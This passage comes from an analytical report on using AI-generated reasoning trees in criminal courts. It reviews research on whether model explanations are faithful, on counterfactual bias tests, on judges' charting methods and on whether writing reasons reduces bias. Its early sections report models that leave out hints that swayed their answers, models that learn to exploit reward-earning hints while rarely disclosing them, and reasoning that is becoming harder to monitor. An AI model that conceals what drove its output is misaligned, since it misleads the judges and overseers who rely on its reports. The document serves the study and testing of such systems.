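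In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's working short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the final answer changed. If a model gives the same answer when half its working is missing, it did not need that half. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these results varied substantially from task to task. The same model may therefore depend on its working for one kind of question and not for another.

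In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested newer models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers planted six kinds of hint, such as an answer suggested by a professor or one from a leaked answer key. Among the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

Young reports that reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long, detailed explanation is not evidence of a faithful one. The researchers also trained models in a setting where exploiting hints could earn rewards. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

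Other results are more encouraging. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than models without this training. Young repeated the Anthropic test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions, and the models mentioned 40 to 90 percent of the hints that had changed their answers. But these rates depend partly on how researchers count a mention. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

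A judge who uses such a system might see only the finished output and not the working. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two in 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Only in the working | 55.4 |
| In both the working and the answer | 32.4 |
| Only in the answer | 0.5 |
| In neither | 11.8 |

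Models differed widely. For one open model from OpenAI, the hint appeared in 93 percent of its working but in none of its 819 answers. The figures are rough because Young counted mentions by searching for keywords, which misses paraphrases and can wrongly count common words such as "source".

This comparison is especially relevant to a reasoning tree because the tree is part of the finished output. A system could write in its working that the police already suspect Ms Caro, give that weight, and then leave it out of the tree.

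The working may also be getting less informative. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the working of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The model can also do many more tasks without writing any working. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, but that the working was still legible and informative.

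Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish five measures, including scores on a varied set of faithfulness tests. None of the three leading American developers publishes all five. A court that buys a system built on one of their models may therefore need to commission its own tests.

### Three ways to connect the tree to the verdict

How much a tree can reveal depends on when the system writes it and what else the system can see when it decides.

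If a system gives its verdict and then writes a tree to explain it, the tree cannot have caused the verdict. The tree could still be an accurate report of the causes, but nothing in this arrangement ensures that it is.

Shen and colleagues' procedure is close to this. The model writes the ultimate fact in the first task, before it has linked any evidence to a finding. It writes a rule of experience only after the link exists, when it is prompted for the experience that the step used. The model is therefore supplying a rule for a step it has already taken, and any rule that fits the step would satisfy the prompt.

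A good argument in such a tree does not show how the system reached its verdict, because several good arguments may support the same verdict. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, asked models to assess 84 false claims about scientific studies, then compared graphs of the models' explanations with graphs of expert fact-checkers' reasoning. In the most favourable setting, GPT-5 gave both the right verdict and an explanation that matched the experts' reasoning for only 32 percent of the claims.

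But GPT-5 also gave good arguments that differed from the experts'. Of the 158 separate lines of argument it gave for its correct verdicts, 19 percent matched an expert's. In total, 82 percent were acceptable, counting those that differed from the experts' but had support in the study and were enough to justify the verdict. A good argument in a tree shows a judge that the verdict is defensible, but not that the system relied on that argument.

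**The tree comes first, but the system still sees the whole file.** The tree can influence the verdict, but so can the rest of the file. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on four tasks outside law. In one, a model checked a factual claim by answering a list of yes-or-no questions and then giving the verdict that followed from them under a fixed rule. The researchers changed some of the answers, left the original material in place, and asked for the verdict again.

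Averaged over 12 models, the verdict on a claim agreed with the model's own list 72 percent of the time. But the model's verdicts agreed with the list both before and after the edit in only 49 percent of cases. The gap between these two figures was about as large on two of the other tasks.

If a court's system behaved like this, a judge could strike out the finding that Ms Caro deleted messages and the verdict might stay the same, because the model would still have the police report. The models were also generally better at following edits that introduced a mistake than edits that corrected one, and a judge would mostly want to make corrections. Telling the models more firmly to prioritize the edited list did not reliably help. These were open models that did not reason at length before answering, so current ones may do better.

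**The system computes the verdict from the tree alone.** Suppose a program returns "guilty" only if the tree marks every element of theft as established. If the judge changes any element to "not established", the verdict must change. The tree is therefore guaranteed to show what this last step relied on, and anyone can read the program's rule.

Somov and colleagues tested a version of this by having models pass their lists to a program that worked out the verdict. The gap fell below three percentage points in most of their tests. What remained came mostly from small models that had trouble passing on the list. (JusticeAgent does not go this far, because its judge is itself a language model and reads more than the graph.)

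The guarantee covers only the last step. A language model still reads the file and decides whether "Ms Caro took the watch" is established. If her birthplace influenced that decision, the program would turn a prejudiced finding into a guilty verdict, and the tree might list only the web pages and the deleted messages as evidence.

A court could reduce this risk by having the model assess each finding using only the relevant documents, with names and origins removed. But someone would have to choose the documents, and other details, such as the use of an interpreter, could still reveal a defendant's origin. The model would also be unable to weigh items of evidence together.

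Some questions are also hard to reduce to a fixed rule. Young describes an earlier method that made a model's reasoning faithful by translating a question into a computer program, but it works only if the question can be translated. A program can check whether the elements of theft are established, but it would be much harder to write one that decides whether Ms Caro was telling the truth about why she went into the room.

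### A test that a court could commission

Testers can learn more about a system by changing a case and running it again. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) distinguishes changes that would have altered an outcome from changes that would not. For example, a driver fined for running a red light would have avoided the fine by stopping, but not by driving a car of another colour. If Ms Caro's tree is faithful, removing what it relies on will often change the verdict, but changing her birthplace should not.

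Changing a trait in this way can reveal discrimination that an explanation leaves out. The Dutch tax authorities once used an algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud. Prajescu and Confalonieri report that it was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. The authorities demanded money back from families who had done nothing wrong. Testers might have discovered the problem earlier if they had changed only the nationality in a sample of files.

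A court could have testers take 100 old files for which the system returned "guilty", make one change at a time, and run each version in a fresh session. As Hu and colleagues did in their sentencing test, they would submit each version separately so that the model could not compare them. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Change to each file | Verdicts that change to "not guilty" |
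|---|---|
| Reword a sentence without changing its meaning | 6 |
| Remove the tree's main finding and all evidence for it | 34 |
| Reverse the tree's main finding and the evidence for it | 52 |
| Remove every finding in the tree that supports guilt, and all evidence for them | 88 |
| Change the defendant's origin from foreign to local, where no tree mentions origin | 15 |

The testers change the file as well as the tree to learn whether the system relied on the finding. Changing only the tree would test whether the system follows the tree, as in Somov and colleagues' experiment. It would have no effect in a system that gives its verdict first.

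The control edit only rewords a sentence, which should not change any verdicts, so the six that did change measure how unstable the system is. Removing the main finding changed 34 verdicts, roughly 28 more than this instability would explain. Without the control, the court would overestimate the finding's influence, perhaps greatly, since rewording changed 14 to 23 percent of verdicts in Sadhu and colleagues' test.

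Reversing a finding changed 52 verdicts, but this is weaker evidence that the system relied on the original finding. If the police now report that Ms Caro's phone was full of messages, that is new evidence in her favour, and it could change the verdict even if the system had never used the original report.

Removing the main finding left 66 verdicts unchanged, but this does not show that those trees were unfaithful. Suppose the deleted messages and the web pages would each be enough on their own for the system to convict Ms Caro. The verdict would change only if both were removed. Testing each finding separately would therefore suggest that neither mattered, even though the system relied on both.

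Sadhu and colleagues faced this problem when they replaced the name of a precedent in a legal text with "Doe v. Roe". At most 22 percent of answers changed, but the rest of the text may have been enough to answer the question without the name.

Removing every finding that supports guilt helps separate the possibilities. In the invented results, this changed 88 verdicts. If these include the 34 that changed when only the main finding was missing, the other findings in the tree were enough for a guilty verdict in another 54 cases. In the remaining 12 cases, the system still returned "guilty" after the testers removed everything the tree cited for it. Something outside the tree must have supported these verdicts, such as a previous conviction or a tendency to convict anyone who has been charged.

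The testers would have to try every combination of findings to learn which ones could together support a verdict. Five findings have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so 100 files would take 3,200 runs, which is practical for a program.

**Swapping a trait.** Changing the defendant's origin changed 15 of the 100 verdicts, while the control changed six. This suggests that origin made the difference in about nine convictions out of 100, although no tree mentioned it. But 100 files are too few to be sure. The counts are compatible with true rates of about 9 to 23 percent for origin and about 3 to 12 percent for the control, and these ranges overlap. With the same proportions in 400 files, they would narrow to about 12 to 19 percent and 4 to 9 percent, and would no longer overlap.

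The testers would have to choose cases in which origin is legally irrelevant and change every detail that reveals it, including birthplace and sometimes the defendant's name. They would also have to guess which traits to test, and the influences may be unexpected. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models playing jurors, varying the defendant's background and courtroom statement while keeping the basic case the same. An emotional appeal could hurt the defendant, because the simulated jurors might take it as a sign of guilt.

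A system could pass all these tests and still have an inaccurate tree. Removing the police report together with the finding that Ms Caro deleted messages might change the verdict. This would show that the system relied on something the testers removed, but not that it inferred that she deleted messages. It might have gone straight from the police's suspicions to her guilt.

### Are judges' reasons any more faithful?

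Judges' written reasons may be unfaithful too. In the war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran repeated, the judges' reasons never mentioned sympathy. Models may be less biased than people in some ways and more biased in others. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that prestige influenced models less than it influenced people in earlier studies. But the models were more prone to the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to see people as more moral because someone has wronged them.

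This is a good reply to the demand that a court reject any system without a complete record of what caused its output. No judge could meet that standard. An appeal court generally examines whether the stated reasons support the decision, not what went on in the judge's head. It could assess the argument in a tree the same way.

But the reply does not support the claim that a tree shows what the system relied on. The tree's argument for the verdict has to be correct in any case. If a court also presents the tree as a record of how the system reached the verdict, the tree has to be faithful to that process too, regardless of how judges behave.

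Nor does it excuse a court from testing the system. Testers can rerun Ms Caro's case through a program with a different birthplace in the file as often as they like, but a judge can't forget the case and decide it afresh. Testing also matters more when many courts share one system. Judges have different prejudices, so a defendant might find a more sympathetic judge on appeal, but a hidden bias in a system used as widely as Shenzhen's could push thousands of decisions in the same direction.

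## How judges and lawyers work with reasoning charts

Even an accurate and faithful tree is useful only if a judge can work with it. The best evidence on this comes from France, where Leclerc and colleagues taught a charting method to 15 serving magistrates in the autumn of 2019. (In France, the term covers both judges and prosecutors.)

Earlier writers on evidence charts usually drew them for cases that courts had already decided, so they worked backwards from the judgment. The French group used two complete case files, as judges receive them. One covered the stabbing of Mr Lambert's neighbour, and the other covered the theft of the watch from Ms Caro's hotel. Both files contained a lot of evidence and left real doubt about guilt.

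### A simplified Wigmore chart

The judge starts by reading the file and making a numbered list of the facts, with the evidence for each. She groups these under "decisive facts", the few findings she will use to decide on guilt. One decisive fact in the Lambert case was that he had no weapon, which rested on two smaller findings: Lambert and the cousin he was staying with both said that he did not carry or own one, and the police found none where he slept.

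She then adds her own views, marked to distinguish them from the contents of the file. A paragraph sign and italics mark a rule of experience. For example, a neighbour saw Lambert run upstairs at about 1 a.m. and quickly return home, and the list includes the rule that someone who does this probably has something to hide. Other signs show that she gives a piece of evidence more or less weight than usual. The Lambert list describes the victim as unreliable because he was addicted to drugs and had taken heroin before the medical team arrived.

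To draw the chart, the judge starts with the question of guilt at the top and works down through the decisive facts to the evidence. She then works back up, marking how strongly she believes each item, and reaches a verdict from the decisive facts alone. There is no rule for combining these facts, so one may outweigh all the others, and two judges may reach different verdicts from the same chart.

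### The two training sessions

The magistrates received the Lambert file before the first session, in Lyon, and decided the case without a chart. Two-thirds thought the defendant was guilty. The researchers then used the file to teach the method, with a chart they had drawn. At the second session, in Grenoble, the same magistrates applied the method to the Caro file. They discussed it with the researchers at the end of each day and filled in a questionnaire at the end of the session.

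The trial had no control group, so nobody can tell what the magistrates would have noticed without a chart. Leclerc and colleagues also do not compare verdicts before and after charting, or give figures from the questionnaires. Their results are observations and comments, which are good evidence of where the method helped or annoyed people, but not of whether it led to better decisions.

### What the charts helped with

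Without the chart, the magistrates tended to list points for the prosecution and the defence but not connect them. The chart made them group related evidence, which exposed the contradiction between two accounts of what the hotel camera recorded. According to the police summary, Ms Caro was in the room for two minutes, which made her story about closing a window look false. Her story became plausible with the detailed log, which showed she was there for 18 seconds. The researchers concluded that the log deserved more weight.

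A careful reader could have found this without a chart. The discovery does not seem to have raised many doubts about her guilt. All the serving magistrates whom the researchers asked that November thought she was guilty, as did the judge who had tried the case. Of the trainee judges asked a year earlier, 40 percent would have acquitted her. The paper does not say whether the serving magistrates answered before or after they charted the file.

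The charts also made subjective steps easier to see, such as the police's inference that a nearly empty phone showed an attempt to hide evidence. This helped the magistrates distinguish what the case file contained from what someone had inferred from it.

Finally, the list and the chart made it easier to write reasons, because they set out the evidence and the inferences in order. Leclerc and colleagues found this especially useful for acquittals, where a judge has to explain why the evidence is not enough. In the Caro case, the chart showed direct evidence that Caro had entered the room but none that she had taken the watch. In the Lambert case, the DNA analysis was reliable but found no trace of the victim in Lambert's flat, so it did not help prove his guilt.

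### Too many items, and nowhere to put a gap

Leclerc and colleagues concluded that routinely charting whole cases was impractical. Even a simple file could easily produce a list of more than 100 items. Investigators now routinely collect phone data, camera recordings, location records and DNA, as well as witness statements. In 2019, French judges received 607,000 criminal cases that had not ended in a negotiated outcome, and the justice system evaluates judges partly by the age of their pending cases.

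The charts also could not show that evidence was missing, because every fact on a chart needed evidence below it. This mattered to the magistrates, since some of the doubts about Lambert's guilt came from what was missing. For example, the police never found the knife. The chart could include the finding that he had no weapon in his room, but not the absence of the knife.

A neighbour had also seen someone leave the building and get into a green car, but the police did not follow this up. The chart could represent the possibility that another person was the attacker, but not the criticism that the police should have looked for him. Some of the magistrates thought this failure should count in Lambert's favour, and the appeal court also found that the police had not investigated the matter enough.

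This problem comes from the drawing rules, and a chart could have a symbol for an unanswered question. JusticeAgent does something similar when it marks an element of an offence as "unestablished". But someone has to notice the gap first. A judge knows from the definition of theft to look for evidence that Ms Caro took the watch, but would not know from any statute to ask about a green car.

### Six facts against three

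Some of the magistrates disputed the researchers' own chart of the Lambert case, saying that the researchers had deliberately selected facts that favoured the prosecution. The chart had six decisive facts in favour of guilt and three against. The researchers had put question marks on two of those three, leaving only the lack of a motive clearly in Lambert's favour. Yet a third of the magistrates had found the evidence insufficient, and the appeal court acquitted him.

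A reader who sees six facts on one side and three on the other will find it hard not to count them, although the method does not involve counting. The count would mislead her even if all the facts were true. One decisive fact was that a weapon had injured the victim, which the police, the fire brigade and an expert all confirmed. He would have had the same wounds if someone else had stabbed him, so the fact has a likelihood ratio of 1 on the question of who did it. Several magistrates wanted to leave it out because nobody doubted it. The court must still establish the injury, but it would fit better in a separate list of settled points.

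They also disputed the wording. The key question was whether Lambert was in the victim's flat during the attack, and only the victim said that he was. The researchers wrote that he "may have been present" rather than that he was, which let them add his own statements and his phone's location, both of which placed him in the area at the time. One magistrate objected that either he was present or he was not, and that if the prosecution could not prove it, Lambert should have the benefit of the doubt. The phone evidence was weak because he lived in the same building and would often have been in the area anyway.

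The same problem arose with Ms Caro. The file did not establish that she took the watch, so someone charting the case might record that she visited the room several times. The visits are easier to prove, but recording them replaces the point in dispute with a fact that only suggests she had the opportunity. Leclerc and colleagues concluded that the choice of decisive facts is inherently subjective and steers the reasoning.

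A chart could avoid some of these disputes by stating its top-level findings as questions. The question "Was Lambert in the victim's flat?" doesn't suggest an answer, and the chart can list evidence on both sides under it and label it "not proved". The judge would still have to choose which questions to ask.

### What changes when a model draws the chart

A language model can list 100 items much faster than a judge can, which removes most of the drafting work, but the judge still has to check them. At 30 seconds per item, comparing 100 items with the case file takes 50 minutes. A judge in Shenzhen who closes three cases a day would spend two and a half hours on this check. She would also have to check the links, and the agent that Shen and colleagues tested drew almost nine surplus links for each one that matched the reference tree.

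AI might help more with finding gaps in the investigation. A model could search the file for people whom witnesses mentioned but the police never questioned, though it could not find a lead that nobody had written down. Such a search could have turned up the driver of the green car.

The model, rather than a person, would choose and word the decisive facts. The French magistrates knew who had drawn the Lambert chart and could ask the researchers to defend it. When a program writes that the defendant "may have been present", the judge has nobody to ask about the wording and may not notice that another was possible. To address this, the model could draft two lists of facts, one for the prosecution and one for the defence, and show the judge where they differ. For Lambert, such lists might have revealed the dispute over the six facts before anyone drew the chart. This idea still needs testing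 with judges.

### Faster reading with JudgmentLens

Researchers have started to test AI systems that display legal reasoning, but mostly with people who are not judges. In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system for people without legal training who want to understand a judgment. They first surveyed 34 people who had been involved in legal proceedings. The most common difficulty, which 71 percent reported, was understanding which evidence the court had admitted. One man said he had wanted to know why the judge found his screenshots of a money transfer insufficient, but the AI he asked only explained legal terms.

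JudgmentLens uses a language model to turn a judgment into several views, including a summary, a timeline and a graph that runs from the facts and evidence to the ruling. A table of evidence gives the purpose of each item, whether the court accepted it, and why. The reader can click an icon next to an item to open the judgment at the relevant passage.

Sixteen people without legal training tested JudgmentLens. On average, they rated their ability to read judgments at 1.7 out of 5. Each person read one 14-page theft judgment as a PDF and another in JudgmentLens, and answered five questions about each judgment. The researchers varied the order and the pairing of judgments with formats so that neither would favour one format.

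| Average result | PDF | JudgmentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken (minutes) | 14.69 | 10.44 |
| Score on the questions (out of 10) | 7.75 | 8.81 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 3.95 | 5.45 |
| Self-rated workload (out of 7) | 4.61 | 2.96 |

Participants were 29 percent faster with JudgmentLens and felt that they understood more with less effort, but the evidence that they did understand more is weaker. Their scores were about one point higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 0.11 points to a gain of 2.24, so the difference could be due to chance.

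The test also provides little evidence about the graph itself, because the researchers compared the whole system with a PDF. When participants ranked the system's parts by usefulness, 11 of the 16 put the summary first and only one chose the graph. The researchers had also checked the system's output against the judgments beforehand and planted no errors, so participants had little opportunity to show whether they would catch a mistake.

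Afterwards, the participants read a third judgment with a PDF and the DeepSeek chatbot. Some found it hard to ask good questions because they did not yet know which points mattered. A display that gives an overview from the start could help. Of the three formats, participants rated the plain PDF highest for how well they could verify information, at 5.5 out of 7, against 4.6 for JudgmentLens and 3.6 for the chatbot. But 13 of the 16 ranked JudgmentLens first for checking sources efficiently. These comparisons are rough, because participants always used the chatbot last and with a different judgment.

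A judge has a harder task than these readers, who had to understand reasoning that a court had already written. She has to work out what happened from the case file.

### Editing an argument in GroundWork

*GroundWork* comes closer to this task because it lets users build and change an argument. Its legal example uses real documents and follows an invented lawyer who defends the US Air Force in a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas. The Air Force had failed to report the gunman's criminal record to the FBI, and the victims' families argue that this failure caused the deaths.

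The tool gathers evidence from six public documents, and most of it supports the families. The lawyer puts the label "confirmed" on the items she has verified and "questioned" on a doubtful inference. The count of supporting items changes immediately, and the tool marks the summary it wrote earlier as out of date.

She then adds two points missing from the tool's argument. The gunman passed a background check and bought his rifle because his conviction was missing from the FBI's database, and the defence replies that he planned the attack himself, five years after leaving the Air Force. When she excludes everything from an inspector general's report, she loses half of the supporting evidence. Most of the rest comes from the trial court's findings and the government's own brief.

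Setting aside one document is a useful test, but it can make the remaining evidence look more independent than it is, because other documents may contain the same information. The trial court, for example, may have relied on the inspector general's report. Similarly, the summary and the log in Ms Caro's case both came from one camera.

The count of supporting items has a similar weakness. According to the tool, the lawyer's new fact about the background check strengthens eight existing items, but one of these is that the sale went ahead because the check came back clean. Counting both would give the same information extra weight and encourage the kind of scorekeeping that made the Lambert chart misleading.

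The researchers showed the tool to four professionals from their own networks: a data analyst, a business executive, a practising attorney and an immunologist. Each session lasted about an hour and included questions about the participant's work and a guided demonstration. The researchers did not measure whether participants worked faster or more accurately with the tool, so the study provides only their opinions.

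The attorney described keeping the connections between evidence and claims "in our brains" and saw value in a lasting record of them. But a link that means "supports" doesn't show a source's authority or date, which the attorney also weighs. For example, a Supreme Court decision can outweigh many lower-court decisions.

The data analyst had a different concern, that a program that sorted documents might take away some of the understanding and control the analyst gained by sorting them by hand. A judge may also learn a file by organising it. If so, a ready-made tree saves her time but may leave her less able to tell whether it is right.

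*SemanticTours* (2025) reports that legal experts also reacted favourably to graph-based tours of legal documents and particularly liked nodes that grouped several items together. The researchers write that a study should still compare how well legal experts perform with their design and with traditional methods, such as a paper copy of the law.

### A graph that worked better than people thought

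The best measurements of performance come from puzzles rather than legal work. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 204 people in the United States a set of 15 questions. They answered each question, read an AI's reasoning about it, and could then change their answer. Some participants saw the reasoning as text and others as a graph with the same content. For five of the questions, the reasoning supported a wrong answer.

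In verbal logic puzzles, people who saw the graph followed the wrong reasoning less often than people who saw the text, by 14 percentage points overall and 20 points on hard questions. On hard questions, they also replaced the AI's wrong answer with the right one more often, by 18 points. But they found the graph less satisfying, harder to use and more demanding than the others found the text. In visual puzzles, people liked the graph more than the text but made worse decisions with it.

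Deciding a case from a written file is more like a verbal puzzle than a visual one, so the first result is encouraging for reasoning trees. But each puzzle had one right answer, which a reader could work out from a few sentences. A judge has a much longer file and often can't check a conclusion this way.

None of these studies compared judges' decisions on the same file with and without a chart, and opinions are a poor substitute for that measurement. The French magistrates' complaints do not prove that charts failed to help them, nor does the praise for JudgmentLens prove that its graph improves anyone's reasoning.

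### What a usable display needs

These studies still suggest some requirements for a display that a judge could use.

**The top of the chart should show few findings.** Leclerc and colleagues recommend five to ten decisive facts. When Wang and colleagues asked ten people how to improve an early version of their graph, one suggested three or four layers with three to five nodes in each, which makes 9 to 20 nodes. A tree in Shen and colleagues' test set has about 45 findings and items of evidence, so a display within these limits would have to hide more than half of them at first.

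In *Utilizing compression and refinement to handle large cases in crime analysis*, van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues describe software that lets crime analysts collapse parts of a graph and expand them again. For a judge, a collapsed finding should still show whether any of the hidden evidence contradicts it. Otherwise, the judge could miss the strongest objection.

Each item in a reasoning chart should link to the exact passage in the case file that it came from. One JudgmentLens user complained that a link opened several passages, all of which had to be reread. The chart should also group documents that depend on the same source, such as the two accounts of the hotel camera.

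The display should show what is missing from the file. The table shows how part of the Lambert file might look, with questions at the top level and each entry linked to its source.

| Question | Evidence for guilt | Evidence against guilt | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he in the victim's flat? | The victim named him | He denied the attack | The identity of the person in the green car |
| Did he have a knife? | None listed | His cousin knew of none, and the police found no weapon where he slept | The knife |
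| Did he have a reason to attack? | None listed | He, the victim and a witness knew of no dispute | A motive |
| Did he clean away blood? | The floor was wet at 1 a.m., next to a used mop | The Bluestar test was negative, and analysts found none of the victim's DNA in his flat | An explanation for the wet floor |

This table contains much of the same evidence as the researchers' chart but gives a different impression, because it shows the gaps next to the evidence and nobody has to turn them into facts. The table still depends on which questions someone chooses. A prosecutor might replace the second question with "Could he have disposed of a knife?"

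**Edits that update the conclusion.** If a judge rejects the finding that Ms Caro deleted messages, the finding that she tried to hide evidence should immediately lose that support. The display should also flag any paragraph of the draft judgment that relies on either finding. A program with fixed rules should do both, since language models often fail to account for such edits.

*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat system that recalculates an argument map in this way. In its example, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth request that month to review a paper. The case for accepting starts at a strength of 40 percent. The researcher raises the confidence in having enough time, from 0.60 to 0.90, and the program recalculates the strength as 52 percent. The researcher then submits the change with a note about other commitments. The model redraws the map, leaving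 out an objection that the note answered, and the strength rises to 63 percent.

The first increase follows from a fixed calculation, but the second depends on the model's decision to drop an objection. A judge should be able to see these changes separately, so she can restore an objection she still considers valid. She should also be able to see the original map, because anyone who can edit the inputs can keep adjusting them until the result matches what they already believe. Nowak and colleagues have not yet tested the system with users but plan to study whether the maps help people find planted errors.

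## Whether stating reasons reduces a judge's bias

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI-built reasoning tree makes judges less biased. The closest is *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), a field experiment in Pakistan that randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first group received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training on how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law. The third took the general course and did not get the assistant.

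Courts with more of the trained judges resolved more cases. The researchers also compared opinions from before and after the rollout and found little evidence that JudgeGPT changed how judges wrote about gender or religion. This is mildly reassuring, but the judges used it mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, not to chart evidence. Neutral wording also doesn't rule out a biased decision, because a judge can convict a defendant out of dislike and still describe him politely.

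There is better evidence on judges and jurors who state their reasons without AI. That evidence is relevant because the tree is supposed to work in much the same way, by making a judge look at the steps of her argument.

### Writing reasons before the verdict

American judges say "it won't write" when they try to write up a ruling they had in mind and find they can't justify it. In the dissertation *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), the legal scholar John Zhuang Liu tested whether writing out reasons also protects a defendant whom the judge dislikes. Liu gave two short cases to 145 judges attending training courses in Zhejiang, China.

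In one case, robbers smashed a woman's car windows and took a handbag containing 80,360 yuan. She chased their motorcycle and hit it, and one of the men died. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence, which would clear her, or excessive self-defence, which would make her guilty of manslaughter. Half of the judges also read that she was a government official and that the money was a bribe she had solicited that day. A separate trial would deal with the bribery, so it should not have affected their decision.

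Some judges decided immediately. Others first wrote down what might justify each of the two verdicts. The rest had to wait one minute before deciding.

| Procedure | Average sentence, bribe mentioned (years) | Average sentence, no bribe (years) | Convicted, bribe mentioned (%) | Convicted, no bribe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide immediately | 2.04 | 0.74 | 70.8 | 55.6 |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
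| Wait one minute | 0.98 | 0.65 | 61.9 | 47.6 |

The bribe added 1.30 years to the average sentence among judges who decided immediately, but only 0.34 years among those who wrote first. Writing therefore seems to have removed about three-quarters of the bias, but each group had only 20 to 27 judges. The reduction of 0.96 years has a standard error of 0.53 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.1 to 2.0 years, so it could be due to chance.

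The published version, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), describes judges who wrote their reasons first as "significantly less affected", but in the dissertation the reduction in bias is significant only at the 10 percent level.

The pause shrank the gap between the sentences by about the same amount as writing did. But it did nothing for the gap between the conviction rates, which was 14 percentage points after a pause and 15 without one. (None of the gaps in conviction rates was statistically significant.)

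If a pause helps as much as writing, the benefit may come from thinking for longer rather than from writing reasons down. Judges spent an average of 206 seconds when they decided immediately, 284 seconds with the pause and 322 seconds when they wrote. Both the pause and the writing also made them less confident in their decisions. To be worthwhile, a reasoning tree would have to reduce bias more than an on-screen timer, which costs a court almost nothing.

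The other case tested whether writing makes judges ignore everything unpleasant about a defendant. A waiter whose employer owed him three months' pay stole cash from his co-workers. Half of the judges read that he had recently served a prison sentence for theft, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. Reading this added about a year to the sentences they gave, whether they decided immediately, wrote first or waited.

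But the instructions also differed between the two cases. In the theft case, judges who wrote before sentencing had to explain why the sentence they were about to give was appropriate. In the self-defence case, they had to find reasons for both verdicts. Arguing both sides may therefore be what reduces bias, rather than writing itself. Shen and colleagues' tree has one ultimate fact at the top and only supporting links, so it resembles the reasons that judges in the self-defence case wrote for just one of the verdicts.

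### The same task in a different order

In another of Liu's experiments, all the judges wrote reasons, and only the order of reasons and decision varied. In the case they considered, a poor man hit a pedestrian while taking his pregnant wife to the hospital by motorcycle after her water had broken. The pedestrian spent 56 days in hospital and lost more income than the man could easily pay. The judges had to decide whether to reduce the compensation.

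Of the 44 judges who decided first, 14 (32 percent) ordered full compensation, compared with 24 of the 37 (65 percent) who wrote their reasons first. The average award was about 138,000 yuan among those who decided first and 183,000 yuan among those who wrote first. Judges who decided first were more confident, at 69 percent against 56 percent, which Liu takes as a sign that they had used their written reasons to convince themselves.

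This is the clearest effect in any of the experiments on judges, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. It is less clear that the effect was a reduction in bias, because all the judges read about the pregnant wife and nobody knows what they would have awarded if they hadn't. Liu treats full compensation as what the law required, but also calls the case close. A judge who reduced the award may have been swayed by pity, or may have thought the law allowed a reduction.

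Following a rule more strictly is different from being less biased. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, note that earlier studies of judges' reasons focused on biases. Their four experiments used hard cases, in which a formal rule and fairness lead to different outcomes, to test whether giving reasons makes people less willing to depart from the rule. A court that wants its judges to write reasons should know whether it hopes to reduce bias or to make them follow rules more strictly.

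Factors other than order may also matter. Liu asked some judges to define a legal term unrelated to their case, and gave others arguments rewritten in more formal legal language with no added information. Both changes seemed to shift decisions in the way Liu expected, though the results were borderline. If these effects are real, a tree written in polished legal prose could influence a judge through its style, regardless of the content of its links.

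### A small effect in Sweden

In a larger test, reported in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) sent a questionnaire to all 667 professional judges at Sweden's municipal courts and to 738 lay judges, who have no legal training. Of these, 239 professionals and 372 lay judges answered.

The questionnaire described an assault trial in which the defendant claimed self-defence. One witness, Tony T, had recently served two years in prison for weapons offences. The judges had to say how much this counted against his credibility. In about half of the questionnaires, they first had to give reasons why it would and why it would not.

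Most professionals gave the conviction no weight either way, including 76 percent of those who answered directly and 79 percent of those who gave reasons. The two groups differed in how many thought the conviction was clearly or strongly to Tony T's disadvantage: seven of the 143 who answered directly and none of the 96 who gave reasons. The conviction carried no weight for 63 percent of the lay judges who answered directly and 61 percent of those who gave reasons.

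Zenker and colleagues estimated an 87 percent probability that giving reasons had lowered the weight professionals put on the conviction, but they call this evidence weak. For lay judges, the estimate was 38 percent, so giving reasons was slightly more likely to have raised that weight.

Zenker and colleagues excluded people who were told to give reasons but wrote none, and could not exclude similar people from the other group. Judges who skip such a task may also be the ones who make snap judgments about witnesses. Removing them from only one group could produce a small difference between the groups even if giving reasons had no effect.

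There was also little bias to remove, since three-quarters of the professionals already ignored the conviction. Zenker and colleagues calculated that a study would need nearly 13 million participants to detect an effect as small as the overall one they found. That figure seems to have a misplaced decimal point, because the standard formula gives about 13,000. Even 13,000 is about twenty times the number of professional judges in these courts.

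The difference between the two groups matters in Sweden, where one professional judge usually sits with four lay judges in a municipal court, and each has one vote. A method that works only for professionals therefore directly affects one vote in five, although the lay judges tend to follow the professional.

### Evidence that shifts to fit a verdict

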